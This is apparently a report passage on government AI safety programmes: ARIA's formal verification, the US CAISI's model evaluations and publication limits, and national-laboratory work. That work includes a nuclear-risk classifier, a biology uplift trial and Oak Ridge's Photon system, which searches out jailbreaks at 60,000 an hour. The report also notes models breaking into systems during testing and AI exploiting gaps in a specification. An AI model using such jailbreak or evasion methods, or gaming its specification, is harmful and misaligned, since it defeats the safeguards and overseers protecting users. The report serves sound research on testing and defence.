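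The tools still draw on a wide range of disciplines. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, and hopes to build it with category theory, which studies how structures combine. Other teams work on databases that accept a new entry only with a valid proof, or on how groups of people can agree on acceptable risks. Much of the approach depends on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, to show that a swinging crane load will come to rest, an engineer can look for a quantity, like energy, that always falls while the load is moving. An AI system can search for this quantity, and a small trusted program only has to confirm that it falls.

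### Proofs for 123 libraries

Dalrymple's forecast about the companies soon looked right. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Verifying the seL4 kernel alone had taken people 20 person-years.

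The new proofs cover less than the one for seL4. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for instance, Claude proved that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result applies only to programs that do one thing at a time. A library that meets this standard could still calculate the wrong answer. But exploiting memory errors is among the most common ways to take over a program, and proving their absence across so many libraries would have been far too expensive a few years earlier.

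This makes it harder to justify public money for writing proofs. ARIA's cybersecurity call, which opened in May, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds and verifies software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. But the teams must build components ready for real use, and ARIA will have a separate red team attack each one. The mathematical tools are also meant for systems such as power grids, where proving things about software is not enough because the behaviour of the physical world matters too.

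ARIA's work may help the companies too. Dalrymple wants AI developers to use its open-source tools as training tasks, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. He thinks both sides would benefit, since better models would make the tools more useful. The training would also improve the models' formal reasoning in general, whatever people then use them for.

### What the specification leaves out

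The main objection to the original design is that nobody can write down everything safety requires. In the battery example, the world model allows for a loss of up to 2 megawatt-hours. If a damaged cable drains 10, the charge falls to 40 − 15 − 10 = 15, which is below the hospital's reserve even though the proof was correct. Engineers can add damaged cables to the model, but there will be other events they haven't thought of.

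The specification can also be incomplete. The system might protect the hospital by cutting power to a street where someone depends on a ventilator at home, because nobody mentioned that person. Clark and Wilson similarly complained that military security rules would let a bank clerk steal. A capable AI system makes the problem worse because it may find a gap that lets it break the spirit of a rule to meet its target. It's hard to see how anyone could even begin to specify every harmful answer for a chatbot that gives advice on any subject.

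Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and people should concentrate on checking those. The programme is therefore building tools that look for hidden assumptions and show users unexpected cases. A specification needn't describe everything good, and could instead limit the probability that an action causes harm, compared with doing nothing. The world models can include uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability, and monitors can compare the models with what happens in use. In the battery example, a monitor would detect a loss of 10 where the model allowed only 2, and could return control to a person.

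That is a good reply for failures that develop slowly enough for someone to step in, but a weaker one if the first unexpected event is the disaster. Someone must also still decide what counts as harm, which is why ARIA sought social scientists as well as mathematicians.

The move to cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulty, because "this program never writes outside its own memory" is a precise statement and covers a large class of attacks. Specifications can be incomplete here too, as the designers of military operating systems learned from covert channels. ARIA's red team should help find such gaps. If it breaks into a component with a valid proof, the builders will know they left something out of the specification or assumed something false, and they can correct it within one of the programme's eight-week work cycles. A comparable trial would be much harder to arrange for a national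 power grid.

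## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: measurement under a security mandate

CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, is part of NIST. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That pays for little outside research, so the centre influences other researchers mainly through the tests and methods it publishes. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do.

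### Why a safety institute went to a standards agency

NIST doesn't regulate AI companies and can't order them to hand over a model. This probably made it a more attractive host for the center in 2023, because the Biden administration needed the companies to cooperate voluntarily. NIST had also published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January, and in October President Biden ordered it to write guidelines for red-teaming.

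NIST has experience getting people to agree on a measurement before they argue about the result. It sells food laboratories jars of peanut butter of known composition so they can check their instruments. For software, the equivalent is a set of test data that developers haven't seen. NIST has long tested face-recognition programs on photographs it does not release, and it did much the same with the poisoned models in TrojAI.

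It also cares about what a score means. ExecutiveGov describes NIST guidance that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80%. If the 100 are a random sample of a much larger set, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04,

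so its accuracy on the larger set could plausibly be anything from 72% to 88%. A company that advertises a two-point lead on such a test has shown very little.

NIST usually publishes advice of this kind as a draft, asks for comments and leaves people free to ignore it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In another report, NIST lists terminology and testing metrics among the areas where people urgently want standards, and expects the private sector to lead in writing them. A voluntary standard can have a large effect on research, as the competition to replace DES did, but only if enough people find it useful.

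### Two lists of priorities

The White House described the institute's tasks when it announced the institute on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department published a new list when it renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Guidelines, benchmarks and red-teaming | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
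| Discrimination by algorithms | Guidance on finding and reducing it | Absent |
| AI-generated content | Guidance on watermarks and authentication | Absent |
| Privacy and transparency | Guidance on both | Absent |
| Foreign models | Absent | Compare their abilities with those of US models, and look for back doors and foreign influence |
| Regulation | Technical guidance for regulators | Voluntary standards, and resistance to "burdensome" rules abroad |
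| Other countries | Share information and research with similar institutes | Represent US interests |

CDO Magazine quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet his department's list focused on national security far more than the old list had.

The shift had already reached outside researchers. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members of the institute's research consortium, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The consortium's more than 200 member organisations could still study fairness, but the institute no longer asked them to.

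The tests seem to have changed less than the lists. When the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they looked at biology, cyber attacks, software development and the model's safeguards, all of which would fit the 2025 list. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. As in Britain, bias had been more prominent in the founding announcement than in the testing.

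The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments to write it (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan asked CAISI to work with developers to test leading American models for national-security risks, and to check Chinese models for security flaws, censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework, and gave CAISI a role in AI Forge.

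CAISI needed AI companies' consent to test their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

### The third name

The latest name came from President Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he also backed industry self-regulation when he spoke about the change in late September 2026. NIST's general page on AI, online since 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September. By 12 October reporters were calling the centre CAISSI.

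*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Since every agency had to adopt it, the name is little evidence of the centre's own priorities. Bill text the House Science Committee published in June is more informative. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law, with "Security" where CAISI had "Standards".

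### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

A measurement agency can check developers' claims about their own models, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) instead found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

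CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance so it couldn't pick them based on the results. It ran V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the American models.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solving hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
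| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | Competition problems | 96–100% | 96–97% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model i has an ability θᵢ, that each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability

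p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, p is one half. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

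V4 Pro trails by 33 to 39 points on the first three tests and by at most seven on the others. One possible reason is that DeepSeek tuned its model, deliberately or not, to well-known public tests. PortBench is private, and few outsiders had access to ARC-AGI-2's questions. But GPT-5.5 was already close to 100% on the mathematics contests, so these could not have revealed a large gap even if one existed. The first three tests also measure different skills from the rest. Giving the models public and private questions of the same kind would be a better check.

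The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the subjects it tested. It counted all five equally, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each, so those two tests made up two-fifths of the weight. V4 Pro did badly on both. Giving hacking less weight would have produced a shorter lag.

Outsiders can make this criticism because CAISI published its scores and method. CAISI also reported that it ran the longer tasks in Inspect, the British institute's software, and that it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it had configured the model properly.

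How far China is behind the United States is a question about competition. The evaluation covered the model's abilities and costs, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests. A later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did cover refusals. NIST (2026) found that the model seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. NIST also found that the model's safeguards still allowed it to help develop cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. Users who run the model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

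CAISI has also published evaluations of an earlier DeepSeek model and of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. This emphasis on Chinese models matches the Action Plan. But CAISI's publications are a poor guide to how it divides its time, because anyone can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's permission, while agreements with American companies may limit what CAISI can say about their models.

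### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in the centre because of national-security concerns. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which summarises the Journal's report, several people familiar with the matter said the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

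Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected. In a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted that the government has to protect infrastructure and stop rivals from stealing technology. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

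The centre continued to publish some work after the reported order, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the order, and later entries in NIST's publications list include joint work with the British institute, an assessment of GLM-5.3 and advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The order may have covered only American companies' models, or the administration may have relaxed it after complaints like Budd's, but the published record doesn't show which.

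Staff changes may account for some of the silence too. In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. Lutnick had meanwhile invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might now alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

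### A classified benchmark

A week before the Journal's report, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It orders the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

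Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no licensing requirement. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

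This section of the order requires the other agencies to consult NIST, through the commerce secretary, but gives it no other role. The draft didn't include even that requirement. A year earlier the Commerce Department had put CAISI in charge of unclassified tests for national-security risks, including cyber attacks. The order left that task in place but gave the decision that matters most to companies to an agency that rarely publishes. It also put cyber attacks ahead of other dangers, since the classified process doesn't cover chemistry, biology or loss of control.

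*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official announced on 3 August that the tests were final. The official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the starting date was also secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration was refusing to hand over key documents.

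### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy starts from what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns in its summary of the order that they can find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Days before the White House announcement in August, Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. If a test used flaws in software that people still run, publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. A test based on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers could reveal how the agency learned it. Developers could also train their models on published questions.

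These are strong reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the method, the scores or the name of the agency that checks them. CAISI kept PortBench's tasks private and still published every model's score on it. Publishing a score may sometimes be dangerous, for instance if attackers could learn from it that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into power stations. The government could delay publishing that score until the developer had added safeguards, instead of keeping it secret indefinitely.

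The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the agency can't catch its mistakes. A reader of the V4 Pro evaluation can see that the eight-month lag depends on how CAISI weighted its tests, but if the NSA's threshold depends on a similar choice, outsiders won't know.

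The federation's paper proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could examine classified work without a commercial interest in the result. But the Defense Department would choose them and already pays them for other work, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies. Universities also couldn't build on the centres' reviews unless the government published them.

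For universities, this kind of secrecy could matter more than the review scheme of the 1980s, in which the NSA asked to see academics' papers before publication. Cryptographers could ignore the agency's advice and keep working, because they needed little more than mathematics and a computer, but hardly any academics can test an unreleased model. They can repeat some of the work after the model is released, when the developer has less reason to change it. Companies that take part will presumably learn something about what the government measures and may work on that, while outside researchers will have to guess.

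### What still reaches researchers

NIST has kept publishing methods. In July 2026 it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using data available nowhere else (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). NIST took the same approach to face recognition. In August it released a draft four-stage procedure for organisations that want to design their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Researchers can use the procedure to study bias or any other problem, so it influences how they test more than which problems they choose.

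DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is a clearer case of the government choosing a problem. Scale AI built it under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which national-security subject to start with, and the government picked chemistry. Most earlier benchmarks contained openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem has 600 questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but whose answers could also help someone make something dangerous.

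Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and less often when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused.

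The finding gives developers and academics the specific problem of making a model's refusals depend on the balance of risk and benefit. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could act on it. To find that out, researchers would have to run experiments on people. The centre is drafting guidance on such studies.

Scale, which keeps the test data private, has a commercial interest in the arrangement. It told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any other area the government cares about.

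## The US national laboratories: classified knowledge and AI for science

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have nuclear weapons experts, biology laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers and long experience with the electricity grid. Some of their recent work on AI safety depends on these advantages, but some could have been done elsewhere. The department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, aims instead to speed up science.

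### How to test for a secret

To find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an AI company can ask the model for a design, but most of its staff couldn't tell a working design from a plausible mistake. A weapons scientist could tell them apart but isn't allowed to say which parts are right.

Even yes-or-no answers can give a secret away. Suppose a design depends on a length somewhere between 0 and 1,024 millimetres, and the scientist says only whether each guess is too high. Each reply halves the range, so ten replies narrow it to

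1,024 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1 millimetre.

A laboratory can avoid this by choosing the questions itself and telling the company only whether the model passed the whole test, however many questions it has. But if the model fails, the company needs to know what to fix, and a single result is little help with that.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, found a way to share more than a verdict. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process. They began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. NNSA then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, and kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic. As an invented example, one sign might be a question about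 enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs. Such a question is suspicious, but including it in the list would not reveal how to design a bomb.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. To protect its users' data, the company tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts based on NNSA's examples. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and tested it again.

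In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. The only errors were therefore the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed. If those made up 3.8% of all the prompts, the share of worrying prompts in the test was

0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 73%.

As with the backdoor detectors in TrojAI, false alarms matter a great deal because most real cases are harmless. The test had few harmless prompts for measuring the false alarm rate, only about 80 if there were 300 prompts in all. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80, but it would raise 370 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations.

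The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic started using it on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than the tests on artificial prompts, although a spy would probably try harder to sound innocent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

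Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. One possible reply is that a model might help by explaining and combining public information. NNSA's red team should know whether Claude could do that. Outsiders can't check because the team's detailed findings are not public, and they can't easily check the classifier without the list of signs. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA's help, but university researchers would still have to invent their own list.

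### The Los Alamos biology study

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of how much an AI model helps people do practical work in a biology laboratory. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave people a little help with written tasks related to biological threats, but written answers don't show whether someone can handle the equipment. Los Alamos and OpenAI planned to watch experts use GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images as well as text. Los Alamos had set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group to encourage this kind of work.

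Los Alamos actually ran a different study, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten of the laboratory's employees had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein that the body turns into insulin. None of them had done such work before. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had ChatGPT, including OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

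| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These differences are too small to show that ChatGPT helped. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten people to the ChatGPT group. If the same seven people would have finished in either group, 126 of those ways would put at least four of them in the ChatGPT group, so a result this favourable would occur half the time by chance. Even the larger gap at the first attempt would occur about one time in four. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary published before the full results, went further and said that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

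The researchers called the study a pilot and argued that such studies should not aim for a single yes or no. They learned more from watching the volunteers. ChatGPT invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which caused a lot of confusion, and some volunteers found its questions distracting. The researchers suggested that developers could reduce the risk of misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also make the models less useful to honest beginners.

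For future studies, they proposed basing the number of people with AI on how persistent an attacker might be. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have about 100 people, which they thought would be enough to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But with a 1% success rate, a group of 100 would contain no successes at all in

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of studies. It would take about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Such studies are also too slow to repeat for every new model, so the researchers recommended running one or more large ones to find out where AI helps, then turning those steps into a test that developers can run automatically.

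A larger study has since taken place outside the national laboratories. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks, half of them with AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks for making a virus. The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 steps, but the same people attempted many of the steps, so the results are not independent. This kind of research therefore doesn't require a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos might contribute more by choosing the harmless tasks that best stand in for the difficult parts of making a real weapon.

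### Attacks on a supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, set up its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. The laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* described the center's purpose as addressing threats already present as governments and companies adopted AI. CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues* that the center would take up problems "nobody is truly systematically looking at".

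One of its questions is how to find a model's weaknesses faster than human red teams can. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes Photon, the centre's program for doing this. Oak Ridge already had software that searched for the best settings for training a neural network. Photon uses the same kind of search to find the best settings for an attack. It starts with published attacks, varies them, and concentrates on those that work while continuing to look for new ones. Many copies run at once, and when one finds an effective attack, the others can build on it. The search stops when the attacks no longer worsen the model's performance.

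On Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, Photon can try 60,000 jailbreaks an hour. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Photon could make 30,000 attempts in half an hour, the number needed to look for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But it tries variations on whatever worked before, so it is better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. Oak Ridge's announcement gives Photon's speed but no success rate against any particular model.

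Begoli's claim of neglect is hard to accept for jailbreaks, which AI companies, universities and the UK institute all study. It is more plausible for some of the centre's other subjects. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, these include AI for satellite images, AI small enough to run on a microcontroller, and the systems that international monitors use to detect nuclear activity. Work on the monitoring systems needs people who understand both AI and nuclear materials. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* lists the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA among the centre's partners, so some of its problems may come from them.

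### Livermore's testbeds for the power grid

In April 2026, Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help run the energy system. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes how a utility or software company can upload a model and run attacks on it. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how well it works when something has failed. For example, a utility could compare two programs for forecasting electricity demand to see which one an attacker could mislead more easily, and by how much.

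A second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July for language models and AI agents. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks vary only the model. How an agent performs also depends on its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on how to do the task, its tools and the system it works on. With three options for each of these six things, there would be

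3⁶ = 729

combinations. Stormbreaker lets users change one or more of them at a time and measure the effect. Changing only one thing at a time would take just 13 tests, including the starting point, but would miss problems that arise only in combination. An agent might be safe with a new tool and safe with a longer prompt, but not with both. Stormbreaker can also make a task steadily harder until the agent fails. The department intends it for studying how AI might help attackers as well as defenders.

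The department has described the designs of both testbeds but has not published scores for particular models. The testbeds contribute to the agenda mainly by adding the question of what an attack on a model would do to a power system, which a general test of chatbots can't answer. Other facilities at the laboratories could support similar work. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists seven laboratories with AI testbeds, at various levels of security, and says teams also use such testbeds for red-teaming.

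### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. The Energy Department is building a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models, and has set 26 challenges for researchers to use it on, ranging from fusion energy to nuclear weapons. Most of the challenges build on the laboratories' existing work, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

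The programme's models team promises to deliver four things, one of which is "evaluation and assurance". According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the team will make open tools and benchmarks to test whether models are robust, scientifically valid and safe, and whether they work on new kinds of problem. The same heading covers measuring how much AI improves productivity, which isn't a safety question. The Transformational AI Models Consortium does much of the technical work. Department of Energy slides list "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation" among the consortium's teams, along with teams that work on AI agents and on AI that improves itself.

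The laboratories' experience with simulations is more useful for Genesis models than for chatbots. Many Genesis models are meant to replace slow physics simulations with fast approximations. Researchers can check such a model, for example one that predicts temperatures in a fusion reactor, against the original simulation and experiments, using the validation methods developed under ASCI. But these tests reveal little about whether an AI agent would deceive the scientists it works for.

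CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* uses "self-improving" to describe AI models that learn from the laboratories' discoveries and then help design the next experiments. This may be more modest than the kind of self-improvement that worried the UK institute's directors, but it still requires substantial safety work, particularly if agents run the experiments themselves.

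The department hasn't published a budget for the safety and security team. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports that the first $320 million in awards included $30 million for the whole consortium. If all of that had gone to safety and evaluation, it would have been 9% of the total. An equal split among the consortium's ten or so teams would have given safety about $3 million, or 1%. Some relevant work may fall outside the consortium, since other awards under the same announcement also called for models that are "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025).

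Later spending has gone mainly to science and engineering. A $293 million call for proposals listed 21 topics. The closest to AI safety was cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI. In October the Department of Energy announced 12 larger projects worth $159 million, on subjects such as fusion, particle accelerators and geothermal energy (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, calls Genesis a $5 billion programme. The consortium's $30 million is less than 1% of that figure.

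### Rare expertise in a programme for adoption

The nuclear classifier is the best evidence that the laboratories bring something rare to AI safety. Anthropic could have built a classifier alone, but it would have had to guess which questions to worry about. CAISI, which has agreements to test several companies' models, also relies on the Energy Department, among others, for help with evaluations. The case is weaker for the biology study and for automated jailbreaks, where other groups can do similar work, sometimes on a larger scale. In both, the laboratories' main advantages were good facilities and staff, which many universities also have.

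There is also plenty of evidence that the laboratories are mainly interested in using AI. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and then move the machine to a classified network. It mentioned its earlier safety work with OpenAI in the same announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed agreements to support Genesis, and the programme's partners have promised more than $800 million in computing, model access and other help (Department of Energy (2026)). So the laboratories test products they also use, from companies that give them resources. A laboratory about to put a model on a weapons network has a strong reason to test it carefully, but also a reason not to embarrass its supplier.

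Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, told Congress he would judge its success by the amount of computing power, the size and quality of the datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. None of these measures safety, though he may still care about it, since scientists are unlikely to keep using models they can't trust. Livermore's testbeds also serve both adoption and safety, because a utility needs to know a model's weaknesses before using it. But a programme with these goals is likely to put most of its safety effort into making AI fit for use, and less into working out where people shouldn't use it.

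The laboratories seem to have unusual knowledge of a few dangers and to spend a small part of their AI money on them. They could contribute more without a large increase in spending, because the nuclear list required expertise and clearances more than computing power. Their budgets may be the main constraint. Los Alamos paid for the biology study from a fund for projects that the laboratory chooses itself, and IFP reports that Genesis draws partly on the same kind of fund. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis, but the House spending bill included no money for the office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. If the new money doesn't arrive, Genesis will have to rely more on existing budgets. Gil disputes reports that his office is already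 diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

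## How government agendas differ from those of universities and AI companies

The national laboratories' AI safety work is mostly about weapons, attackers and whether AI is fit for use. The UK institute, CAISI and the defence agencies also make security a high priority. How unusual this is depends on what universities and AI companies work on. Several studies have counted their papers, and one surveyed experts on what they would fund.

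### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an early survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, each assigned to the category that fitted it best. Of these, 31 were about human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about tests for dangerous capabilities. Only two were about safety by design, which includes formal proofs, and none were about AI control or risks from several AI systems interacting.

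The companies' incentives explain much of this. Training on human feedback started as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend people, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. Delaney and colleagues predicted that three subjects would progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities: safety by design, risks from interacting AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test remedies. They left out control because they expected companies to gain more reason to work on it. Governments have since funded the first two subjects, through ARIA's mathematical tools and through DARPA and Alignment Project work on groups of agents.

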